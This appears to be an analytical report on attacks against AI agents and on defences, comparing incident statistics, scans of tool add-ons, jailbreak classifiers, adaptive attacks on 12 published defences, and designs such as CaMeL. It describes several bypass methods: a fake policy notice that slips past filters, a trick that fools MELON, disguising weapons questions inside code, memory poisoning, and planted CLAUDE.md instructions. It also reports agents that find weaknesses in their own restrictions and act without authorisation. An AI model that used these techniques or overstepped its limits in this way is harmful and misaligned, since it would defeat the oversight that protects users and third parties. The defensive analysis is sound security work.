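An earlier study by Lakera, which Check Point owns, sorted attacks from 30 days in the last quarter of 2025 by their aim. @IT's *AIエージェントが「自律的に動くほど」侵入されやすい？* (2026) reports that the most common aim was to extract the system prompt, followed by getting restricted content by presenting the request as analysis, role-play or something similar. Either is a jailbreak when the model's own user does it, so jailbreaks would probably rank first in a count of attempts.

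Lakera combined data from its protection product with data from a simulator where people practise attacking agents without threatening anyone. Lakera also found that indirect attacks succeeded after fewer attempts than direct ones, so counting attempts makes indirect attacks look less important than they are.

Check Point reports that "high-risk prompts" rose from 2% to 4% of prompts over a year. These are prompts that risk exposing sensitive data, though readers could easily mistake the figure for a count of attacks. The company says most such exposure comes from employees' ordinary, approved use of AI.

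### Tools and skills that agents load

Agents often get new abilities from add-ons that strangers publish, such as MCP servers and skills. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic developed. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a large study of vulnerabilities in skills, describes a skill as a package of instructions and code that extends what an agent can do.

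Security companies have examined many of these add-ons. Check Point (2026) published results from Lakera's review of MCP servers. Noma Security looked at both MCP servers and skills, and Help Net Security summarises its work. Snyk (2026) and Straiker counted dangerous skills, and Straiker focused on ClawHub, a marketplace for OpenClaw users.

| Count | Sample | Result | What an add-on needed to qualify |
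|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera, in Check Point | 10,000 MCP servers | 40% | A security weakness |
| Noma, in Help Net Security | Hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills | One in four MCP servers | A risk of running arbitrary code |
| Snyk | 3,984 skills | 13.4% | A critical security issue |
| Snyk | The same skills | About 37% | Any security flaw |
| Straiker | Skills on ClawHub | About 5% | Malicious or "grey-area dangerous" |

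The results range from 5% to 40% mostly because the companies counted different things. A legitimate tool can have a weakness because its programmer was careless, or it may be risky just because it is useful. For example, the most common risk Noma found was the ability to change data, which an agent needs to update customer records.

Some of these figures become more alarming when repeated. Snyk found 1,467 skills with a flaw of any severity, but calls them "1467 Malicious Payloads" in its headline. In the same headline, Snyk reports prompt injection in 36% of skills, which is so close to the share with any flaw that it may have used one result for both. Straiker then cites Snyk as finding prompt-injection payloads in roughly a third of packages.

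Unit 42 used a more precise test on all 49,943 skills listed in OpenClaw's registry in early 2026, comparing what each skill claimed to do with what it could do. A skill failed if it had an undisclosed ability, which can be dangerous, or if it claimed a permission it never used, which Unit 42 considers almost always harmless. Because the test counts both, the failure rate does not measure how many skills posed a threat.

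More informatively, Noma reported that half of the MCP servers that could communicate externally also accepted untrusted input and had access to sensitive data. These are the conditions Willison warned about, so an agent connected to such a server may be vulnerable to data theft through planted text. But the figure does not show how often such theft has happened.

The security companies in the table all sell protection for software or AI, so they benefit when add-ons look dangerous. That is a reason to check what they counted, but not to ignore their figures.

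### How far a scan can overcount

Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* is unusually open about how uncertain such counts are. The security company gave an AI agent the source code of about 19,000 MCP servers, and the agent reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second agent using the same model removed obvious hallucinations, leaving just over 15,000.

The researchers then gave a random sample of 2,287 to an agent using a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which accepted only 438, or 19%. If the same proportion held for the whole set, about 2,900 vulnerabilities would remain, roughly a sixth of the original number. That estimate might be too high or too low, since the second model could accept false reports and reject real ones, so the researchers reviewed the 438 by hand.

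A single count from an automated scan can differ severalfold from the true number. The errors may also vary by category, so the kind of flaw that a scan finds most often may not be the most common one.

### Ox Security's half a million components

Between July and October 2026, Ox Security, which sells software security tools, analysed 542,207 open-source components, including MCP servers, skills and packages from npm and PyPI. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 22% of the MCP servers that Ox flagged as suspicious contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the description an agent reads before using a tool, and 16% ran code when installed or imported. Among flagged skills, the figures were 26% and 0%.

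These percentages cover only the flagged components, so they do not mean that 22% of MCP servers attack their users. Infosecurity Magazine does not say how many components were flagged. The 0% for skills is unsurprising, because a skill is often just a text file that runs nothing on installation.

Ox's counts depend heavily on how it defines its categories. Ox also reports that 44% of the skills contained instructions telling agents to send data out, well above the 26% it counted as prompt injection or tool poisoning. Some of these skills may send data for a good reason, such as giving a weather service the user's city. But if the others send it against the user's interest, they meet the definition of prompt injection used here, and Ox's 26% is too low.

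Ox's study supports the claim that attackers do not need malicious code to misuse an agent. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, Ox's research lead, points out that the agent already has the permissions and the attacker only has to persuade it to use them. Like the planted email, this is a reason to work on either the model or its permissions.

### Demonstrations and CVE numbers

Researchers' demonstrations are a poor guide to how often incidents occur, because researchers choose their targets and tend to publish successful attempts. Ox's earlier research on MCP, published in April 2026, also shows that one problem can produce very different counts.

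ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that Ox found some applications that let users supply a command to start an MCP server. These applications ran whatever command they received, even when no MCP server started. Ox ran commands this way on six services belonging to companies with paying customers. It traced the problem to Anthropic's original MCP code and estimated that 200,000 servers were at risk.

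Anthropic told Ox that this was not a valid security vulnerability because users have to approve the change. It later advised caution with this kind of connection and said developers were responsible for securing their own code. Ox's research produced ten CVEs. A CVE count would therefore show ten problems, but Ox would attribute them to one design choice, and Anthropic would say that none were in its own code.

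Jailbreaks rarely get CVE numbers. CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws requires one, so it can include Langflow's login and code-execution flaws but not the false stories that GTG-1002 told Claude. Many software flaws can be fixed in a particular version of a product, which makes them easy to list. A jailbreak may work on several models with slightly different wording, and there is no agreed rule for when two wordings count as the same jailbreak. A ranking based on CVEs would therefore put integration failures far ahead of jailbreaks, regardless of how much harm each causes.

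The number of exposed servers doesn't measure harm either. Check Point reports that a critical flaw in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computers, left roughly 300,000 servers leaking information to the internet. That count doesn't show how much of the information attackers read.

### Who notices a jailbreak

A company that loses data through a stolen token can often find evidence of this in its own logs. If an attacker used a jailbroken model, the victim usually sees the intrusion but not the model's role in it. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes several intrusions run with AI and says that in most of them, AI's role came to light through the attacker's mistakes or the AI provider's monitoring rather than detection by the victim.

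IBM also reports that one in four malicious breaches was "AI-enabled", mostly through deepfake impersonation and malware, and that these breaches cost $6 million on average. The one-in-four figure is hard to interpret because, as Check Point Research points out, malware written by AI usually contains no AI and behaves like any other malware. Some organisations in IBM's study may therefore have guessed at AI's role in their breach or missed it. Even a correct report of AI use would not show whether the attacker had to jailbreak a model or just asked it for help.

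Model developers have better evidence, but only about their own users. Check Point analysed the messages of The Gentlemen, a ransomware group with more than 330 published victims by May 2026. Its members preferred Chinese AI services with weaker restrictions and discussed running a model themselves, but admitted they did not know how. A threat report from Anthropic or OpenAI would not cover the group's use of those services, and a victim would probably record the attack as ransomware without counting it as misuse of a model.

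Jailbreaks can also seem to become more common only because developers have become better at detecting them. The published count is therefore a minimum, and nobody knows how far it is below the true number.

### One incident can have several causes

Even with a complete record, analysts would have to decide how to classify each incident. In the theft of Mexican government data, the attacker pasted hacking instructions into CLAUDE.md, a file that Claude Code reads at the start of every session and treats as authoritative. Claude followed the instructions in later sessions without a new jailbreak. An analyst could call this a jailbreak, because the user wrote the instructions, or a flaw in the harness, because the software loaded them without checking them.

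The Bissa Scanner campaign is hard to classify. Its operators stole login details for AI services from more than 30,000 files that developers had accidentally left online, and criminals can use the stolen accounts to misuse a model. One person might record this as an integration failure at the developer's company, while another might record it as an attack on somebody else with a jailbroken model.

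Incidents can also be misclassified through simple mistakes. Help Net Security describes two types of failure as needing no attacker, but gives the Amazon Q coding extension as an example, even though someone hijacked it with a malicious code contribution.

A small invented example shows how much these decisions can matter. Suppose that ten companies with email agents each suffer one incident.

| Incidents | What happened | Entry point | Missing control |
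|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A planted email made a summarising agent send out customer data, using a permission it did not need | Model | Software |
| 1 | A planted email got an agent that answers customers to promise a refund | Model | Model |
| 1 | A manager talked the agent into drafting a fake bank letter | Model | Model |
| 3 | A thief found the agent's token in a public file and used it | Software | Software |

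Two analysts can classify the same ten incidents correctly and still recommend different spending. One who counts entry points will find that attackers got in through the model in seven cases and the software in three, and would recommend spending on the model. One who counts the control each company should have had will find eight failures of software and two of the model, and would recommend spending on permissions and credentials.

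Answering both of the earlier questions for each incident shows overlap that assigning a single cause would hide. A perfect model would have prevented seven of the ten incidents, and correct software would have prevented eight. The totals add up to 15 because either remedy alone would have stopped the five thefts by the summarising agents.

Weighting the incidents by cost can change the order again. If each stolen token led to a loss of $100,000 and every other incident cost $1 million, a perfect model would have saved $7 million and correct software would have saved $5.3 million.

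### What ranking do the figures support?

The published figures do not support any ranking of failures by total harm. Such a ranking would require a record of the loss from each incident and every defence that would have prevented it, for a sample that does not depend on who noticed the incidents. IBM's survey comes closest, but its respondents are victims, who often cannot tell whether an attacker used a jailbroken model.

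Among organisations that knew someone had breached their AI systems, weaknesses in connected software and cloud settings were the most common causes up to February 2026. This ranking and the gap between organisations with and without access controls give companies that run agents good reason to check permissions and credentials first. Prompt injection still deserves attention because it cost more than the average breach and may have become more common since then.

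This ranking does not cover jailbroken models used to attack third parties, because IBM asked companies about attacks on their own AI. If thieves used a jailbroken model to rob a bank without attacking the bank's own AI, the robbery would not appear in that part of the study.

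## What hardening the model and restricting the system each achieve

Unlike incident counts, tests of the defences can show how often attacks get past a defence, how much work the agent refuses or leaves unfinished because of it, and which losses remain possible even when it works.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adjusted their attacks to defeat each of 12 published defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

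Most of the attacks were automated. A program wrote a candidate attack, measured how well it worked and used the result to write a better one. In one version, a language model rewrote the best attempts so far. In another, the program also retrained the model that wrote the attacks. The team also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people looked for attacks by hand.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
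|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks the trusted text, or repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an instruction optimised to prevent jailbreaks | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to resist prompt injection | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to resist prompt injection | 96% |
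| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate model screens the text | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate model screens the text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret word | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again on a harmless task and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Meta SecAlign's was 2%, for example.

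One attack got past a filter by posing as an office notice about a new company policy, which required anyone who rescheduled a meeting to log the change by deleting a temporary file. A filter strict enough to block that text would also block many real notices. Attackers defeated MELON, which runs the agent a second time to check for attacks, by adding an instruction to ignore the malicious part if only summarising the file. This made the second run look innocent.

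In a selected set of tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants, taken together, succeeded every time.

These percentages don't predict how often a real attack would work, because Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks large computing budgets and, for the filters, access to the filter's confidence score. They also used different tests for different defences, so the rows of the table can't be used to rank them. Their results show that a low success rate for old attacks is almost no evidence that a defence is secure. The researchers still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

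All 12 defences are designed to change or filter what the model does. The paper therefore doesn't compare them with restrictions on what an agent can do after an attack on its model succeeds.

### Classifiers for one dangerous subject

A defence with a narrower aim has held up much better. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a new version of the classifiers that their employer, Anthropic, uses to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

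The previous classifier checked requests and answers separately, and attackers exploited this. Some scattered the words of a forbidden question through a long computer program and asked the model to reassemble them. Others told the model to replace the names of chemicals with harmless words, so the answer looked innocent to a classifier that had not seen the request. The new classifier reads each answer together with the request that produced it.

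Running a classifier of that kind on every conversation would take about 50% more computing than the old system, so Anthropic first screened conversations with a small program called a linear probe. The probe uses activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it writes. At each token *t*, it calculates σ(*W*·ψₜ + *b*) from them, where ψₜ stands for the activations, *W* and *b* are weights learned in training, and σ converts the result into a probability that the conversation is harmful. The probe adds almost no computing because the model has already done most of it. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system needed only 3.5% of the computing that the old one did.

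Testers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours to find a single method of getting detailed answers to eight weapons questions. One attack got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, but none got answers to all eight. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged one request in 2,000.

The gain over the old system is less certain than it looks, because it is measured from only one successful attack. At the old system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four such attacks on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Cunningham and colleagues also acknowledge that expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

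Even a successful jailbreak can leave the attacker with a less capable model. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% when it had to answer through one of these disguises, and to 32% through another.

Anthropic's test covered only weapons jailbreaks, which probably explains much of the difference from the filters that Nasr and colleagues defeated. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, but an instruction to delete a file may be legitimate. The test therefore does not show that the same method would stop a planted email.

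### How much a defence adds to a trained model

Training already makes current models refuse most openly harmful requests, so the useful measure of a defence is what it adds to that training. Mia and colleagues measured this in agents built on two small open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The defences added little against plain harmful requests. Without any extra defence, the Qwen agent complied with 3.67% of them. Self-Reminder, which reminds the model to behave responsibly, cut this to 1.01% but raised the agent's refusals of harmless requests from 2.4% to 4.8%. For Llama, the same defence reduced compliance only from 2.5% to 2.0% and raised refusals of harmless requests from 8% to 22%. Two other defences reduced compliance to 0%, but only by making the agent refuse every request, including harmless ones.

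Jailbreaks gave a very different result. Nine published attacks on Llama succeeded 34% of the time on average. GCG, the attack that Rando praises, never worked, but another called AutoDAN worked 76% of the time. A defence called SafeProbing reduced the average to about 5%. With it, Llama took about 14% longer to respond to ordinary requests and refused slightly fewer harmless questions. On Qwen, it nearly doubled the response time.

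A good jailbreak defence can make a small model much more resistant to attack, sometimes with little overhead. But the tests used existing attacks rather than ones designed for each defence, and the results above suggest that a determined attacker would do better. Larger commercial models may also be more resistant before any defence is added.

The same study shows that an agent can look safe from its final answers while its memory and plans are still unsafe. One attack, MINJA, plants harmful material in the agent's memory. When the researchers had the model evaluate its own answers, harmful final answers fell from 17% to zero. But about 96% of the memories they examined were still unsafe, and the agent retrieved the planted material every time. With another attack, 94% of the agent's plans were unsafe even though none of its final answers were.

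### Prompt injection in the newest models

Developers' own tests suggest that recent models resist planted text much better than older ones, though the results depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the developer's safety report on the model). VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports the figures for Opus 4.8.

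| Model and task | Attempts allowed | Extra safeguards off | Extra safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, writing code | 200 | 0% | Not reported |
| Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | Not reported |
| Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, browsing | 1 | 31.5% | 0.5% |

Opus 4.6 was safe in one job and fairly easy to hijack in another, so a company needs the hijacking rate for the job its agent will do. The extra safeguards also made Opus 4.8 far safer, so a business that connects the model to its own browser software without them would take a much bigger risk than Anthropic's customers do.

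The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in Anthropic's test of browser agents, which covered 129 scenarios. Attacks could still succeed in practice. If the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks a browsing agent might meet, a true failure rate of 2.3% would produce a perfect score about one time in 20. Real attackers will also look for methods the test did not include.

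A broader test by the security firm Gray Swan allows comparison between companies. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results from Anthropic's system card. Given 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.4% and 43.9% against two other versions of GPT-5.6. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts did against Opus 5. Anthropic chose which results to publish, but an outside firm designed the test.

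OpenAI published less evidence. According to VentureBeat, its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 reported tests in only one setting, using only known attacks. That is weak evidence, given what happened to the 12 defences.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test reported. But when Anthropic tested it as an agent without the production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A model can get better at resisting prompt injection while getting worse at refusing malicious requests from its own user, so a buyer has to check both.

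### What repeated attempts do to a low failure rate

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each independent attempt has a *p* = 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes *n* = 200 attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Cutting *p* to 0.1% lowers that to 18%, but the attacker can restore the old odds by trying about ten times as often. An even chance of success takes 69 attempts at 1% and 693 at 0.1%, and sending 693 emails is not much harder than sending 69.

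Real attempts are not independent, and published data show how far the formula's predictions can be from measured results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from an earlier Gray Swan test at three different attempt counts. The middle column below shows the formula's predictions based on the single-attempt rate.

| Attempts against Opus 4.5 | Formula | Measured |
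|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the formula predicts 38% after 15 attempts, and the measured rate was 20%.

One likely reason is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that planted text never fools half of a company's agents and fools the other half 2% of the time. The average is still 1%, but after 200 attempts on each agent, an attacker will have fooled about 49% of them, instead of the 87% expected if every agent were fooled 1% of the time.

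The formula can also be too optimistic. It assumes the odds of success are the same on every attempt, but a real attacker may learn from each failure, as the automated attacks on the 12 defences did. IBM's testers pointed out that attackers could practise on their own project before attacking a valuable target. Monitoring can make the formula too pessimistic, since a company that notices the first 20 attempts may block the rest.

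If the developer removes the email agent's ability to send anything out, planted text can fool the model on every attempt without causing that loss, whatever the values of *p* and *n*.

The exception is a flaw in the control itself. Claude Code's approval rule, for instance, did not cover the `ping` command. If there is a 5% chance that the control has a flaw the attacker can find, independent of whether the model resists the attack, an 87% chance of loss still falls to about 4%. But once someone finds such a flaw, exploiting it usually works every time, and may work against every customer who uses the same product.

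### Removing one of three abilities

Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and outside communication is a simple guide for developers, who can prevent data theft by removing any one of the three.

For the sales manager's agent, outside communication is the easiest to give up, because a summary can appear on her screen without the agent sending anything. The developer also has to block less obvious routes, such as links and images that carry data in their addresses when her mail program loads them. Removing untrusted content would limit the agent to mail from colleagues, and removing private data would cut it off from customer records. Either restriction would make it useless for summarising customer mail.

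The trifecta covers theft of data but not other kinds of damage. An agent that deletes files on a stranger's instructions has leaked nothing. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, builds on Willison's idea to cover more of these cases. It says that in any one session, an agent acting without supervision should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes input that the company can't trust.
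- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, Meta wants a person to supervise the agent or some other reliable check on its actions.

The rule works only if the developer counts what an agent can reach indirectly, which takes some judgement. The job that sorted Cline's issues read text from strangers and could run commands. It also had a route to the credentials for publishing Cline, through a cache it shared with the publishing job. A developer might have missed this third property because the job had no direct access to the credentials.

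Supervision is also weaker than it sounds, as the approval step in IBM's bug-fixing assistant showed.

Many useful jobs need all three properties. For example, an agent that answers customers has to read their messages, look up their records and reply. A developer could divide the work between sessions, with one reading the messages and another acting on them. But if the first session passes its notes to the second, those notes can include text that an attacker planted in a message.

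### Planning before reading the mail

CaMeL is meant to let an agent do such jobs safely. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes it as a "dual LLM" pattern, in which one model decides what to do and a separate model reads untrusted text. Suppose the sales manager asks her agent to summarise the morning's customer mail and send the summary to her deputy, Priya.

1. A planning model receives the manager's request and a list of tools, but none of the emails. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python: fetch the mail, summarise it, look up Priya's address and send her the summary.
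2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time.
3. When the program reaches the summary, the interpreter gives the emails to another model that has no tools. This model can only return text or a value, such as a date.
4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may see it. The summary inherits the labels of the emails that went into it.
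5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a security policy. The policy might let employees receive customer data and block every other address.

If one of the emails contains an instruction to send the customer list to a stranger, the reading model may accept it as legitimate. But that model can't send anything or add a line to the program that the planning model has already written.

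The policy matters when the plan depends on untrusted text. For example, the manager might ask the agent to send a contract to whatever address a customer gives in his message. The address comes from outside the company, and only the check in step 5 can stop the contract from going to a thief.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which proposes changes to CaMeL for business use, distinguishes it from a sandbox. A sandbox that permits email permits all email, including a plausible message containing stolen data. CaMeL checks each message, taking into account where its contents came from.

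In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested their CaMeL defence on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks such as handling email and bank payments. They reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the defence. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* says CaMeL is substantially more secure on AgentDojo than spotlighting, prompt sandwiching and filtering the list of tools, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness.

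A company that handles customer data can reasonably accept a loss of seven percentage points, but the loss will be larger for some jobs than for others. CaMeL suits tasks whose steps the planner can work out in advance. It works much less well for an agent that investigates bugs, because the agent has to read each file before deciding what to do next.

### What CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL restricts actions, but a planted email can still cause the model that reads it to write a false summary, and the manager may then make a bad decision herself. The policy, which somebody has to write for every tool, can also be wrong. A cautious policy will keep interrupting users with approval requests until they stop reading them.

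The interpreter is software too, so it can have flaws. *Operationalizing CaMeL* says that even a restricted version of Python keeps features that make programs hard to analyse in advance, which prevents strong guarantees about where data will flow. It recommends a special-purpose language with simpler conditions and limits on how many times a loop can repeat.

Groups of agents create another gap. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes an attack in which text planted in a database passes from one agent to another. CaMeL is safe partly because the planner receives only a trusted request. If an agent treats another agent's message as a trusted request, and that message contains a stranger's words, the stranger influences the plan.

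CaMeL also treats the user's requests as trusted. If the manager asks for a fake bank letter, the planner is supposed to carry out her request. The trifecta and the Rule of Two, which protect a company and its customers from outsiders, also treat the user as trusted. None of the three is a defence against jailbreaks or was designed as one.

### What products use

Products already on sale commonly use simple restrictions, such as Claude Code's approval step and the blocked channels in the products on Willison's list.

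Designs that track data through an agent seem to be rarer. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft has developed one called FIDES, which controls the flow of information so that blocking an injection does not depend on a model's judgement. The article does not list FIDES among the protections in use, which are specially written system prompts, spotlighting and a filter called Prompt Shields. Adaptive attacks beat spotlighting more than 95% of the time, so a customer should not rely on it alone.

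### Three products with different first priorities

The better defence depends on who is likely to attack and who controls the harness. The three products below are invented illustrations.

| Illustration | Likely attacker | Who controls the harness | First priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public chatbot without tools | Its user | The company that runs it | Refusals and filters |
| An email agent that answers customers | A stranger who sends it mail | The company that runs it | Narrow permissions |
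| A general coding model sold to strangers | Its customer | The customer | Refusals, classifiers and account monitoring |

Only the user writes to the public chatbot, and it can only reply. Its permissions can't be narrowed further, although the company still has to protect its website and the stored conversations. The remaining risk is what the model tells people. For a shop's chatbot built on a weak model, that risk is mostly embarrassment, and the tests on Qwen and Llama suggest that a clumsy extra defence could block more customers than attackers. A chatbot that could explain how to make a biological weapon needs something like Anthropic's classifiers. If they flagged one request in 2,000, a service with a million requests a day would refuse about 500 of them, which is reasonable for that kind of protection.

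Suppose the model in a company's email agent follows the instructions in only one planted email in 1,000. An attacker who sends 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. The company can't retrain the model, but it can protect everyone else's data by limiting the agent to the sender's own records and to replies to that sender. To prevent unintended large refunds, it should also have the software hold any refund above a small amount until a person approves it. A more robust model helps with the remaining risks, such as false promises in a reply.

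A customer who wants to use a coding model to break into a bank's systems will not restrict it with a sandbox, as the intrusions by GTG-1002 showed. CaMeL would not help either, because he is the trusted user. The model's developer can refuse requests, apply filters, watch for suspicious accounts and decide who gets the most capable version.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows how this hinders honest customers. The company says its classifiers will still block some harmless or borderline work, though with fewer mistakes than Fable 5 made at launch. Only vetted people and organisations get direct access to the less restricted Mythos 5.1. Unlike its predecessor, Fable 5.1 lets all customers look for vulnerabilities in source code, which should answer part of Moussouris's complaint about defenders.

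Many of the coding model's customers will be honest companies that build agents with it. Each runs its own harness and deals with strangers, so its first job, like the email company's, is to restrict its agent's permissions. The developer can work on refusals at the same time, because it and its customers have different staff.

### What official bodies advise

Official advice on agents is new. The US standards agency NIST was still asking the public how to secure them in January 2026. In May, the Australian Cyber Security Centre published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) jointly with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. It recommends using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. One of its examples, in which phishing emails contain instructions for an agent that monitors the inbox, is very close to the case of the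 sales manager's agent.

Read strictly, the guidance would rule out an agent that answers customers, since it has to see their records. Many companies will ignore that part of the advice, because the jobs worth automating usually involve sensitive data. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a summary of the same guidance. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC warns against overly broad access and recommends least privilege and short-lived credentials.

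The NCSC went further on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which agents had done things nobody authorised. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes this as interim advice that formal guidance will eventually replace. The agency tells organisations not to rely solely on the safeguards in a model or an agent framework, because attackers can bypass them. Its other recommendations include:

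- Decide how much autonomy the job needs, and work out what could go wrong, before deploying the agent.
- Block network connections by default and allow only the ones the task requires.
- Give each agent its own identity, with short-lived credentials where possible.
- Name the people responsible for the agent, and monitor what it does.
- Be able to stop it immediately, if necessary by cutting its connection to the model.

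Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC recommends robust sandboxes for higher-risk uses, but Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* says organisations should "always" use sandboxes. Both say that a sandbox is not enough on its own. The agency warns that an agent may find weaknesses in its own restrictions, as OpenAI's agents had done a month earlier. It also wants agents to identify themselves to the outside systems they contact, which would have helped Hugging Face work out who was attacking it.

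Several of these measures would have helped in earlier cases. The NCSC tells organisations to include OAuth grants, the kind of access the Drift thieves used, when estimating how much damage an agent could do. A quick way to stop agents would have helped OpenAI if its staff had decided to use it.

The measures take work to maintain. Harshil Parikh of the software-security company Checkmarx told Professional Security that companies don't budget for monitoring an agent as they would for monitoring a human user. Checkmarx builds agents with such controls, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but his complaint is consistent with the missed warnings at OpenAI.

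The advice favours system-level defences partly because both agencies are writing for organisations that run agents, which can change permissions today but can't retrain Claude or GPT. It is sound for a company like the one with the email agent. It is much less useful to a developer deciding how much to spend on jailbreak work, since the people who misuse the developer's model won't be following NCSC guidance.
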